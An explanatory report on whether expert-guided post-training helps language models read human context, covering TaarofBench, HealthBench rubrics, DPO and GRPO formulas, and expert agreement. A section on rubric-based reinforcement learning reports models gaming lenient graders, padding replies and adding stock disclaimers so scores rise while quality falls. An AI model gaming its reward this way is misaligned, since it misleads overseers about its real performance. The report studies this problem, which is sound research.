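# Whether expert-guided post-training can close gaps in how AI models interpret human context

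## What the gap is and how its closing is measured

Large language models, which run products such as ChatGPT and Claude, are computer programs that write text in reply to text. They handle plainly worded questions well but do worse when the meaning of a message depends on something its writer left unsaid, such as an intention, a feeling, a social norm, an earlier conversation or the purpose of a profession. The term human context covers all of these.

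Developers try to correct models' misreadings of human context during post-training, which follows the main training run. Post-training is expert-guided when its examples, ratings or marking criteria come from people with recognised skill in the task, such as clinicians, teachers or investors. Its success depends on how much of the gap between the model and a skilled person it closes on the task the experts taught, and on how much of the improvement carries over to other tasks.

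### Taarof and TaarofBench

The Persian custom of taarof illustrates the gap. Taarof is a system of ritual politeness in which people offer more than they mean to give and refuse what they mean to accept. At the end of a ride, an Iranian taxi driver may tell the passenger, "Be my guest." An Iranian passenger recognises this as a courtesy and insists on paying, while someone new to the custom takes the offer literally and leaves without paying.

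Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025), in *We Politely Insist*, built the first test of whether language models can take part in such exchanges. TaarofBench consists of 450 short role-play scenarios. Each gives a place, two roles, some background and the first speaker's line, and the model supplies the reply. The team took 30 types of taarof from 15 academic and cultural references, wrote 150 scenarios, and used OpenAI's GPT-4 to produce two variations on each. Five native speakers reviewed the results. In 70% of the scenarios, custom calls for taarof. In the other 30% it would be out of place, as when an employee brings a traditional tea to a meeting and a refusal would seem disrespectful. Without this second group, a model could score well by refusing everything.

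GPT-4 also marked the replies. For each one, it received the scenario and a description of the expected behaviour, and answered yes or no to whether the reply showed that behaviour. The researchers marked 50 replies by hand and agreed with GPT-4 on 94% of them.

To set a human standard, the team gave 30 of the scenarios to 33 people in three equal groups. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B (a small open model from Meta) and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 with extra training on Persian text.

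| Who answered | Correct where taarof is expected | Correct where taarof is out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers, raised around the language | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| People with no Iranian background | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| The five models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

Where taarof was expected, the models scored 40 to 48 percentage points below native speakers and about as well as people who knew nothing of the custom. An automatic politeness classifier rated 84.5% of Llama 3's replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% were right for the situation.

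All five models date from 2024, and nobody appears to have published TaarofBench scores for their successors. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, still relies on the Llama 3 figures. The closest current evidence concerns mock politeness, in which courteous words carry an insult. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (Kang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of it built from expert commentary on a Chinese palace drama. GPT-4o scored 49.3% and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, scored 73.5%, but Astra's score was only 58.4% when it had to describe how each listener would take a remark. The 2025 taarof figures therefore probably understate what present models can do, by an unknown amount.

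### What post-training adds

Developers first train a model to predict text. The model, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, guesses the next word or piece of a word in a vast body of text, and after each guess the training procedure adjusts the numbers to make the correct continuation more likely. The resulting base model contains a great deal of information about language and the world, but it only continues text. An explainer from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of asking the base version of GPT-3 for the capital of France. The model might add "(2 points)" because the question looks like a line from an exam paper.

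Post-training turns this predictor into a model that answers requests. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) groups the methods into three types. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example answers. Preference training shifts it towards the answer that raters preferred in a pair. Reinforcement learning has the model produce its own answers and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Post-training was once a small final step. According to industry estimates that Lambert reproduces, it used 5% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computing power in early 2024 and will use 55% in the last quarter of 2026.

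A post-training dataset is tiny compared with the text used to train the base model. CSET describes fine-tuning as a way to "channel and refine" abilities the model acquired earlier. If that is right, whether a few hundred expert examples can correct a misreading depends on why the model made it.

### Three causes of a misreading

A wrong reply to the taxi driver can have three causes, and each calls for a different remedy.

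- **Missing skill.** The model cannot make the judgment, however the user words the request. It needs more training, or a more capable model has to replace it.
- **Unused skill.** The model can make the judgment, but an ordinary prompt does not bring it out. A better prompt may be enough, and a small amount of training may make the improvement permanent.
- **Missing information.** The prompt leaves out a fact that any reader would need. If nothing in the conversation points to Iran, accepting the free ride is a reasonable reply. Someone has to supply the fact, or the model has to ask for it.

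The simplest way to tell whether a model lacks a skill or has it but doesn't use it is to keep the model fixed and change the prompt. When Gohari Sadr and colleagues translated their scenarios into Persian, DeepSeek V3's score rose from 36.6% to 68.6% where taarof was expected, and GPT-4o's rose by 33 points. Only the language changed, so the models must already have had a good part of the skill. Gohari Sadr, the paper's lead author, told IBM in an interview that the models could define taarof and list ten examples of it, but then failed to practise it in a role-play.

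Deleting the words "in Iran" from the English scenarios lowered Llama 3's score by 11.7 points and Dorna's by 4.5, as one would expect if those models had been relying on the information. The three larger models' scores barely changed, so those models had made little use of the country when it was given.

Information helps only a model with enough skill to use it. When Kang and colleagues added the full scene to the prompt in the mock-politeness study, accuracy rose by 3.7 points for Gemma-4-31B, a mid-sized open model, and fell by 3.3 points for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Adding a short excerpt from the expert's commentary then raised Gemma from 65.7% to 85.2%, while Qwen3-8B reached only 60.6%. These gains are partly due to the commentary stating what the speaker meant, which reveals part of the answer. A textbook definition of mock politeness lowered the score of every model that received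 it, by 4.6 to 15.8 points. Emami, one of the TaarofBench researchers, gave IBM a reason to expect little from definitions: "Spell it out as an explicit rule, and it stops being taarof."

Some results have more than one possible explanation. *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat, 2026) tested seven small models on Persian customs, including taarof. The models averaged 76.7% on factual questions and 55.4% on questions that required applying such knowledge to a scene. The scene questions may simply be harder, but the models may also know that a custom exists without recognizing when it applies.

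Training on more Persian text did not teach that skill. Llama 3.1 8B correctly rejected 73% of descriptions in which someone broke a custom. Its Persian-adapted version, Dorna2, rejected 30% of them, but accepted 91% of descriptions of correct behaviour, compared with Llama's 63%. The adaptation seems to have taught the model to agree with statements that sound Persian. Dorna also did no better on TaarofBench than the Llama 3 model it is based on.

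### The share of the gap closed

Sadr and colleagues then trained Llama 3 on taarof. They set aside 105 scenarios for testing and used the other 345 to build 532 training examples, keeping all variations of a scenario in the same set. The expert guidance was indirect. The expected behaviours came from the scholarly references and the native speakers' review, while the five models and GPT-4 generated the example replies, and the researchers filtered GPT-4's by hand.

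A raw gain in points is hard to compare across studies, since one test may leave 10 points to gain and another 50. A more useful measure is the share of the gap closed:

share of the gap closed = (trained score − untrained score) / (human score − untrained score)

"Untrained" here means before the training being studied, since Llama 3 had already been through Meta's general post-training. On the test scenarios where taarof was expected, it initially scored 37.2%, against 81.8% for native speakers, a gap of 44.6 points. Preference training raised its score to 79.5%, a gain of 42.3 points, which closed 95% of the gap (42.3 / 44.6).

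| What the researchers did | Score where taarof is expected | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.2% | 0% |
| Put 12 worked examples in the prompt | 57.6% | 46% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.0% | 49% |
| Preference training | 79.5% | 95% |

The second row is a simple form of expert prompting, in which experts write instructions or examples for a model without retraining it. This is the main alternative to training, and here it did almost as well as supervised fine-tuning. The reported percentages imply that 78 test scenarios called for taarof, and that supervised fine-tuning got only one more of them right than a prompt with a dozen examples.

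The 95% for preference training is impressive but much less exact than it looks. With only 78 test scenarios, the share of the gap closed could be anywhere from about 75% to 115% from sampling error in the trained score alone. The true uncertainty is larger because the 78 are variations on only 26 originals. The model also scored higher on the test scenarios (79.5%) than on those it had trained on (68.4%), which is the reverse of the usual pattern and suggests that the test scenarios happened to be easier. Supervised fine-tuning produced the usual pattern, with 93.5% on the training scenarios and 59.0% on the test, because that model had largely memorised the training scenarios.

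The choice of human standard also affects the result. Preference training closed 185% of the gap when measured against heritage speakers, who scored 60%. Native speakers are the better standard for taarof, though even they gave matching answers only 88.5% of the time. The 11 native speakers answered a sample of the whole benchmark rather than the 105 test scenarios, so the two scores in the denominator come from different sets of questions.

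In scenarios where taarof is out of place, accuracy rose from 63.0% to 70.4% after preference training and to 77.8% after supervised fine-tuning, which gives some reassurance that the model had not merely learned to refuse. Native speakers scored 90.9%, so these gains close 27% and 53% of the gap, but they are based on only 27 test scenarios. Megerdoomian, another of the researchers, told IBM that the models got "a little better" at recognising when taarof was not appropriate and that knowing when it is remains the harder problem. That does not match the team's own figures, in which both methods produced larger gains where taarof was expected.

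### Near and far transfer

The share of the gap closed measures improvement on the task that the experts taught, and transfer is improvement beyond that task. Near transfer is improvement on the same kind of judgment in a new dataset, format or setting. A taarof-trained model would show it by better handling scenarios that other people wrote, or conversations of ten turns instead of a single turn. Far transfer is improvement on a different kind of task in a different subject, for example if the same model became better at using a pupil's wrong answer in mathematics to work out what the pupil had misunderstood.

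The TaarofBench gains are evidence of neither. The 105 test scenarios were new to the model, but they came from the same source as the 345 training scenarios. Both sets use a template that opens with "Imagine we are in" and nearly always names Iran. Both also draw on the same 30 types of taarof, and since there were 150 original scenarios across those types, most types in the test set must also have appeared in training. GPT-4 labeled the training replies and scored the test, using the same written expectations for both. A model could do well by learning to decline offers and play down compliments in prompts of this form, and the test could not distinguish that from a better grasp of when an offer is sincere.

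Testing a model on new examples from the same dataset rules out the crudest form of memorisation, and a model that fails on them has learned nothing useful. A model that passes may have learned either the custom or the habits of the people who wrote the questions. TaarofBench also tests only one very particular kind of interaction in one culture, as *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) observes.

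Kang and colleagues faced the same difficulty and did more to address it. Their training and hidden test items come from separate episodes of the same drama, with the same cast, so a model might score better by learning the characters' relationships. To check for this, they renamed the characters. The trained model's accuracy hardly changed (63.4% before, 64.1% after), whereas Qwen3.8-Max, a far larger model without the special training, dropped from 67.9% to 58.2%. Renaming removes one shortcut but doesn't change who wrote the questions. To measure near transfer, the team used six outside tests of implied meaning and sarcasm in Chinese and English, none of them used in training. The trained model beat its untrained version on these too. Sadr and colleagues ran no such test and left to future work whether a model that has learned taarof would be any better at another culture's customs.

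## How expert judgment is put into a model

Developers have four main ways to turn an expert's judgment into something a training procedure can use. The expert can write a good answer, choose the better of two answers, list the criteria a good answer should meet, or explain in words what is right and wrong with an answer.

Suppose a user writes, "My mum died last week. Can you give me a template to cancel her phone contract?" The user wants a letter, but the first sentence changes what a good reply looks like. A tactful person would acknowledge the death briefly and then supply a letter that works, with spaces for the account number and the date of death. Four replies are possible:

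- **Reply A** offers a sentence of condolence and then a usable letter.
- **Reply B** offers condolence and advice on coping, but no letter.
- **Reply C** supplies the letter and nothing else.
- **Reply D** assumes that the user wants a better deal and compares tariffs.

### Expert-written answers

In supervised fine-tuning, an expert such as a bereavement counsellor writes reply A, and training makes the model more likely to produce it. The model reads the request and gives a probability to every possible next token, meaning a word or piece of a word. The loss, which training tries to reduce, depends on the probability it gave to each token that the counsellor wrote:

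loss = −Σ log p(token | request, earlier tokens)

A token that the model assigned a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one that it assigned 0.01 adds 4.6. Training therefore changes the model most where it assigned a low probability to the counsellor's words.

Each token adds one term to this sum, regardless of its importance. If the condolence takes up 12 of the reply's 150 tokens, it supplies 8% of the terms, even though it was the reason for asking a counsellor. Most of the other terms train the model to write letters, which it could probably do already.

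The finished answer also doesn't show which replies the counsellor would have rejected or why she stopped at one sentence of condolence. From a single example, the model could learn to acknowledge grief, or it could learn to begin every letter about a phone contract with an apology. Varied examples can make the intended lesson clear, but a model may memorise a small set, as the fine-tuned taarof model largely did.

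### Expert comparisons

Choosing between two answers takes less time than writing one, so developers often ask experts to compare answers. If the counsellor prefers reply A to reply C, developers can use her choice in two ways.

The older way is to train a reward model, a separate model that gives any reply a numerical score, r. Its loss for this comparison is:

loss = −log σ(r(A) − r(C))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), which converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Its output is the reward model's estimate of the probability that the expert prefers A to C. If the model scores A at 2.0 and C at 0.5, that probability is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. If the scores are swapped, the probability is 0.18 and the loss is 1.70. After training on many comparisons, the reward model can score replies that no expert has seen, and reinforcement learning uses those scores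 to train the main model.

The reward model only approximates the expert, and training against it eventually exposes its errors. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton that showed this effect, which researchers call over-optimisation. Training beyond a certain point lowered the quality of replies, as measured by a more reliable "gold" reward model.

The second way is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It needs no reward model and adjusts the main model directly:

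loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(A) / p₀(A)) − log(p(C) / p₀(C))])

- **p(A)** and **p(C)** are the probabilities that the model in training gives to each whole reply.
- **p₀(A)** and **p₀(C)** are the probabilities that a frozen copy, saved before this training began, gives to the same replies.
- **log(p(A) / p₀(A))** measures how far training has moved reply A. It is zero if nothing has changed and positive if A has become more likely. The matching term does the same for reply C.
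- **The square brackets** contain the difference between the two movements, which training tries to increase.
- **β**, often about 0.1, controls how closely the model stays to the frozen copy. With a larger β, a smaller movement is enough to reduce the loss.

At the start of training, both ratios are 1, the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training makes A ten times as likely and C a tenth as likely, the bracket rises to 4.6 and the loss falls to 0.49. The loss depends only on how A's likelihood changes relative to C's, so it can also fall when both replies become less likely, as long as C's likelihood drops by a larger factor.

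Both methods discard the reason for the expert's choice. A choice between two replies carries at most one bit of information, and it doesn't record how strong the preference was. If a counsellor prefers reply A because it acknowledges a death, but A is also longer and more polite, any of those three differences could explain her choice.

*Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in judge models, which pick the better of two answers. The paper separates choosing a criterion from applying it rigorously. In mathematics the criterion is plain, since the answer has to be correct. In a conversation with a grieving person, the hard part is mostly knowing what matters, and a reward for the right verdict gives no separate credit for that.

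### Expert rubrics

A rubric records some of the reasons. Here the counsellor gives 5 points for recognising the loss and 3 for a usable template. A grader, usually another language model, decides whether each reply meets each criterion. The score is the points earned divided by the 8 available.

| Reply | Recognises the loss (5) | Usable template (3) | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | 1.0 | 1.37 |
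| B | Yes | No | 0.625 | 0.34 |
| C | No | Yes | 0.375 | −0.34 |
| D | No | No | 0 | −1.37 |

The last column comes from group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method. The model writes several replies to the same request, and the method compares each score with those of the rest of the group:

advantage = (score − mean) / standard deviation

The mean of the four scores is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.364, so reply A's advantage is (1.0 − 0.5) / 0.364, or about 1.37. The update then makes every token in A and B more likely and every token in C and D less likely. The strength of the adjustment is proportional to the advantage, so it is four times as strong for A as for B. Over many requests, replies that resemble A become more common.

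Each reply has a single advantage, which applies to all its tokens. The update therefore makes C's letter less likely, even though nothing is wrong with it. The update also pushes more strongly toward the similar letter in A, and these effects should average out over many groups, but the method never identifies the missing condolence as the fault.

Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the size of the differences between scores. Scores of 0.52, 0.505, 0.495 and 0.48 would produce the same four advantages as in the table. If all four replies earned the same score, the model would learn nothing from the group.

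The weights also let reply B, which is kind but contains no letter, beat reply C, which does what the user asked. The counsellor may have meant only that recognising the loss matters more, not that it can replace the letter. *ExecRubrics* (2026) observes that most rubric systems add up weighted checklist items, and a plain sum cannot express a condition such as "condolence counts only if the letter is there".

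All-or-nothing marking removes further detail. The rules for rubric writers in *PanCanBench* (2026), a test of models on pancreatic cancer, call for full credit or none whenever possible. This makes marking more consistent, but it also gives a clumsy condolence the same credit as a well-judged one.

### How HealthBench turned physicians' judgment into rubrics

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, applied this method on a large scale. *Dissecting HealthBench* reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries developed 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations. OpenAI built HealthBench as a test, but researchers have also used its rubrics as a training reward.

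Each conversation ends with a message from a user, and the model under test writes the next reply. According to *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for harmful or misleading content. The grader adds up the points for every criterion that applies to the reply and divides the total by the sum of the positive points alone. A result below 0 becomes 0.

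Every criterion also belongs to one of five categories: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following. Several of the seven conversation themes concern human context directly. One tests whether a model notices that the user left out an important detail and asks for it. Another tests whether it adjusts its language for a patient or a professional.

In one conversation, a clinician describes a haemophilia patient whose joint is still bleeding after treatment and whose blood pressure is falling. Ravichandran and colleagues list four of the criteria:

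- The reply tells the user to call for help in the first one or two sentences (+10).
- The reply fails to direct the user to emergency help (−10).
- The reply mentions fluid resuscitation (+7).
- The reply recommends factor replacement and gives specific dosing (+8).

The tested reply mentioned fluids but gave no dose and did not tell the clinician to call for help. It earned −3 out of 25 points on these four criteria, which is scored as 0. Together, the first two criteria give 10 points for an early instruction to call for help, 0 for a late one and −10 for a missing one. Physicians can therefore recover some of the detail that yes-or-no marking removes, but they need another criterion for each additional grade of judgment.

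The physicians wrote most criteria for a single conversation, but another 34, the consensus criteria, apply across many. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which used 3,474 of the conversations to test Google's AI Overviews, reports that about 85% of the criteria in that set were specific to one conversation. About 70% described content to include, and the rest described content to avoid. A typical answer had 12 criteria, with a range of 2 to 48.

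OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grades the replies. HealthBench includes 60,896 physician verdicts on 29,511 replies so that researchers can check such a grader. These verdicts cover only the consensus criteria, so they don't test the grader on the conversation-specific criteria that make up most of the rubrics. Physicians also disagree with one another about whether a reply meets a criterion, which limits how closely any grader can match them.

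*GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival medical benchmark, argues that HealthBench gives no clear rationale for weighting some criteria above others and no formal link to the strength of the medical evidence. In *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), a language model flagged 29.6% of the criteria in HealthBench Professional, a related test, for bundling several checks together and 65.4% as misaligned or too rigid. These rates varied substantially depending on which model did the flagging, so they are weak evidence of how common the faults are.

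It is also unclear how much physicians' input improves training. In *Compute as Teacher* (2025), rubrics that a model wrote for itself worked about as well as HealthBench's physician-written rubrics for two of the three models tested. Reinforcement learning with the machine-written rubrics also beat supervised fine-tuning on machine-written answers for all three models, scoring 0.38 against 0.28 for the Llama model. Because no expert wrote those answers, the second comparison is better evidence about the two training methods than about the value of expert demonstrations.

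### How a model can satisfy a rubric without understanding

In the phone contract example, a model could earn the 5 points for recognising the loss by writing "I'm so sorry for your loss" whenever a request mentions a death. It would then write the same to a solicitor who cancels contracts for dead clients every week. Because the grader checks only whether the condolence is there, the score doesn't show whether the model worked out that this user was grieving.

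Training can make this kind of behaviour more common. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical and scientific questions with machine-written rubrics. One model graded the replies during training, and a panel of three stronger models from different companies checked its grading.

In the medical run that used GPT-4o-mini, the weaker of two training graders, the whole panel rejected 39% of the criteria the model had newly gained credit for at the first check. By the end, the panel rejected 65%, so most of the apparent progress at that stage was false. With the stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the rejection rate stayed between 15% and 21%.

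The researchers found three kinds of grading error, in fairly similar proportions:

- The grader gave credit when a reply met only part of a criterion.
- The grader treated something unstated as if the reply had stated it.
- The grader accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of the specific point.

The second kind could easily occur in the phone contract example. Reply C's letter might contain the phrase "following the death of my mother", and a lenient grader might count this as recognising the user's loss. C's score would rise from 0.375 to 1.0, and its advantage from −0.34 to +0.84, the same as A's. B's advantage would fall from +0.34 to −0.08, even though B was unchanged. Training would then favour the letter without a condolence as strongly as the letter with one. *MetaRubric* (2026) calls credit for missing content "vacuous credit" and reports that correcting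 it can reverse a reply's advantage.

A better grader reduces these errors but cannot penalise a fault that the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare replies from the original model and the version trained under the stronger medical grader. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's replies gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

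The likely explanation is what the rubrics reward. In the training rubrics, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that a reply could meet by including something, and only 8.6% to correctness or to leaving something out, so a model can gain points by writing more. HealthBench has a milder imbalance, at 76.1% and 22.5%. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a criterion that rewards advice to consult a healthcare provider, which a model can satisfy by adding a stock disclaimer to every reply.

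This evidence is limited because all the judges were language models, the researchers ran each training configuration only once, and they did not test whether rebalancing the rubrics would remove the problem. Still, under the stronger grader, the trained model's HealthBench score kept rising until the end of training, while judges without a rubric preferred the model it had started from. A higher score on a rubric is therefore weak evidence that people would find the replies better.

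In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) used a model to insert a single error into replies to medical questions from HealthBench, then scored the original and altered versions with HealthBench's own rubrics. Twelve reviewers with clinical training, including doctors and medical students, examined a sample and judged in 80.3% of their reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or the patient's care.

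The rubrics often missed these errors, and a tie between the two versions was the most common result. The original reply won most of the comparisons for only three of the 13 error types. Its overall win rate was 0.599, counting each tie as half a win, where 0.5 would mean that the rubrics could not distinguish the two versions. Wrong doses were among the errors the rubrics caught least well, even though the reviewers unanimously agreed that dosing errors mattered.

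A physician listing what a good answer needs cannot foresee every wrong dose a model might invent. Similarly, reply A would still score 1.0 if its letter contained a made-up legal deadline. Planted errors may differ from those that models make unprompted, and nobody had checked the original replies for mistakes.

One remedy, proposed in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), is to hide a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that the model never trains against exactly the same rubric twice. This reduces the reward for exploiting any single criterion, but it can't add a criterion that nobody wrote. A more direct check for human context is to use pairs of similarly worded requests that call for different replies. A rubric for the solicitor's request could deduct points for condolences, much as TaarofBench includes scenarios in which ritual politeness would be out of place.

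### Written feedback

An expert's written comments can include things that a checklist leaves out. The counsellor might write about reply C, "The letter is fine, but it ignores what she has just told you. One sentence about her mother is enough, and she didn't ask for a list of support groups." This comment covers what is wrong, how to fix it and what would be too much.

Reinforcement learning still requires numerical scores, so a grader has to convert the comments into them. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) studied how to do this when expert time is scarce. In their method, a model trains against a grader that stands in for the expert, while the researchers watch for over-optimisation. The expert then criticises a new batch of the model's answers, the researchers use the criticism to update the grader, and training continues.

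In one test, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote short stories. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, wrote plans for experiments in AI safety research. A larger Claude model played the expert in both.

The researchers first trained each model directly on the expert's scores for about 100,000 answers and treated the result as the maximum. They defined the performance gap as the distance from the model's starting score to that maximum, so 100% means matching the result of this very expensive training. The measure doesn't show how much of the gap between a model and a human standard was closed.

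| Method | Gap recovered, stories | Gap recovered, research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Train against the cheap grader as it stands | 8% | 39% |
| Use feedback to improve the writer's prompt, without training | 0% | 25% |
| Put expert guidance in the grader's prompt | Up to 35%, with 50 times less expert data | About 35%, with 30 times less |
| Fine-tune the grader on the feedback | About 80% with up to 20 times less, or 100% with 3 times less | 100% with 10 times less |

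Adding guidance to the grader's prompt closed about a third of the gap, but for the research plans it did no better than the grader without guidance. Fine-tuning the grader closed all or most of the gap, though the largest savings in expert data were on the story task, where the gap did not fully close. The second row is close to expert prompting, which did much worse here than in the taarof experiment.

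The experts' written comments were more useful than their scores for training a grader. When Ye and Benton trained a grader on scores alone, starting from 20,000 expert-marked stories, over-optimisation began within 200 training steps in every round. A grader trained only on the comments, starting from 3,000 stories, recovered about 80% of the gap, as much as one trained on both comments and scores.

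These savings may not carry over to human experts. A language model can write thousands of critiques on request, whereas a clinician who spent ten minutes on each would need 500 hours to write 3,000. Human experts may also be less consistent than a model. The study covered two tasks with one or two runs per method, and neither involved replying to someone in a real situation.

The written route also loses information at its last step. Training uses only the score that the grader derives from the counsellor's comments, not the comments themselves. If the grader interprets her remark to mean that longer condolences are better, the model will learn to write longer ones.

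### Rationales compared with rubrics

Hong and colleagues trained judge models on HelpSteer3-Preference, a public dataset in which people chose between two replies and explained their choice in a sentence or two. A teacher copy of the model reads the person's explanation, and a student copy of the same model does not. Training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's at each token, so the explanation can affect individual words. If someone wrote that a reply was difficult to read, for example, the teacher becomes likely to name readability as a criterion, and the student learns to do so without seeing the explanation.

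Rationales helped most on subjective questions. A judge model with 30 billion parameters reached 76.7% accuracy on everyday chat when trained with rationales, compared with 74.1% when trained on verdicts alone. On one of the two mathematics tests, training on verdicts alone did better, at 87.4% against 81.4%. One would expect this pattern if rationales mainly teach a judge which criterion to apply.

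To compare rationales with rubrics, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 write a rubric for every pair of replies. The rubrics were 7.7 times as long as the rationales on average. The researchers then trained a smaller judge, with 4 billion parameters, on each kind of feedback and tested it on two outside benchmarks.

| Training signal | RM-Bench | RewardBench v2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | 81.92 | 70.35 | 76.14 |
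| Machine-written rubrics | 84.14 | 67.08 | 75.61 |
| Human rationales | 83.66 | 71.74 | 77.70 |
| Machine-written rubrics, with masking | 84.61 | 70.69 | 77.65 |
| Human rationales, with masking | 84.72 | 73.36 | 79.04 |

Masking excludes the tokens at which the feedback made the teacher most certain of its wording, since copying those may encourage the student to memorise particular phrases. Rationales scored 2.1 points higher than rubrics without masking and 1.4 points higher with it. Almost all of the difference came from RewardBench v2, and the two were nearly equal on RM-Bench. Hong and colleagues suggest that a rationale directly states the reason for the choice, while a rubric adds criteria that had little to do with it.

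The comparison changes both the form of the feedback and who wrote it, because people wrote the rationales and a model wrote the rubrics. It also covers only one small judge, and the annotators were not necessarily experts in the subjects they judged. It therefore can't show that physicians' rubrics are worse than physicians' comments. Rationales do have a practical advantage, because an expert who compares two replies already has a reason for her choice, and recording it in a sentence takes far less time than writing a rubric.

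## How far experts agree with one another

Expert-guided post-training treats an expert's judgment as the right answer, but experts often disagree. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how clinicians helped the company retrain ChatGPT for conversations about psychosis, suicide and emotional dependence on the chatbot. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies and agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71–77% of the time, which OpenAI called "fair" reliability. OpenAI did not publish how many clinicians judged each reply, or how often they would have agreed by chance.

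### Raw and chance-corrected agreement

The 71–77% figure is raw agreement, the share of verdicts that match. Raw agreement can be high even when raters judge at random. If two clinicians each labeled a random 85% of replies desirable, they would still agree on about 75% of all replies (0.85² + 0.15²).

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

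A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. The same 74% raw agreement can give very different kappas:

| Share of replies each clinician calls desirable | Chance agreement | Kappa at 74% raw agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.48 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.19 |
| 85% | 74.5% | −0.02 |

OpenAI picked conversations that were likely to produce bad replies, so its clinicians probably saw a reasonable mix of good and bad ones. But without the proportions of each, nobody can calculate kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance.

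Correcting for chance can substantially lower measured agreement between experts. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan and had two physicians judge whether a model's reply met each criterion. The physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 criteria. Because the replies met about half of the criteria, chance agreement was near 50%, and kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.51.

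*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the verdicts of HealthBench's physicians, usually two of whom judged whether a given reply met a given criterion. They were unanimous in 77.5% of these cases, slightly more than in Japan. But 77% of all verdicts were "met", so they would have agreed about 65% of the time by chance, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.37.

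When nearly all replies are good, a few disagreements about the rest can pull kappa close to zero, even if the raters were careful. HealthBench instead uses macro-F1, which scores agreement on "met" and "not met" separately and averages the two. As *ClinConsensus* (2026) explains, this keeps the more common verdict from dominating the result. Macro-F1 between HealthBench physicians ranges from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the theme of the conversation.

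### Why some judgments produce more agreement

Clinicians can agree well when a rubric specifies what to look for. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) tested VERA-MH, a chatbot safety test from the mental-health company Spring Health. Six of the company's clinicians rated simulated conversations on five points, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts. Their agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and allows for more than two raters.

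Three psychiatrists agreed far less in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), where they rated 360 chatbot replies for eight qualities on five-point scales. The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the replies. The ICC ranged from 0.30 for active listening down to 0.09 for boundaries, meaning how clearly the reply conveyed the limits of an AI. Alpha for boundaries was −0.20, which is less agreement than chance would produce. The ICC falls when the replies are of similar quality, so these figures partly depend on which replies the psychiatrists saw.

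Both groups trained beforehand. The Spring Health clinicians also used a 30-item form, received feedback after every 30 conversations and worked for the same employer, all of which could have brought their ratings closer together.

The rubrics differed too. One of the psychiatrists gave a high mark for boundaries only if the chatbot stated that it was an AI and not a professional, and she gave 92% of the replies 2 out of 5. Another was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. The VERA-MH rubric takes marks off if a chatbot never reminds the user that it is an AI, so the Spring Health clinicians did not have to decide whether this reminder was needed. Their high agreement shows that they could apply the rule consistently, but they might not have chosen it themselves.

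Agreement also drops when raters have to infer what someone felt or intended. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), three communication experts rated conversations in which one person supported another. Their agreement, measured by a weighted kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.77 on how much practical advice the supporter gave, but 0.29 on whether the reply communicated an understanding of the other person's feelings. People wrote these replies, so the figures may not carry over exactly to model output, but HealthBench shows a similar pattern. Physicians there disagreed most, on 30% of cases, when judging whether a model would seek missing context.

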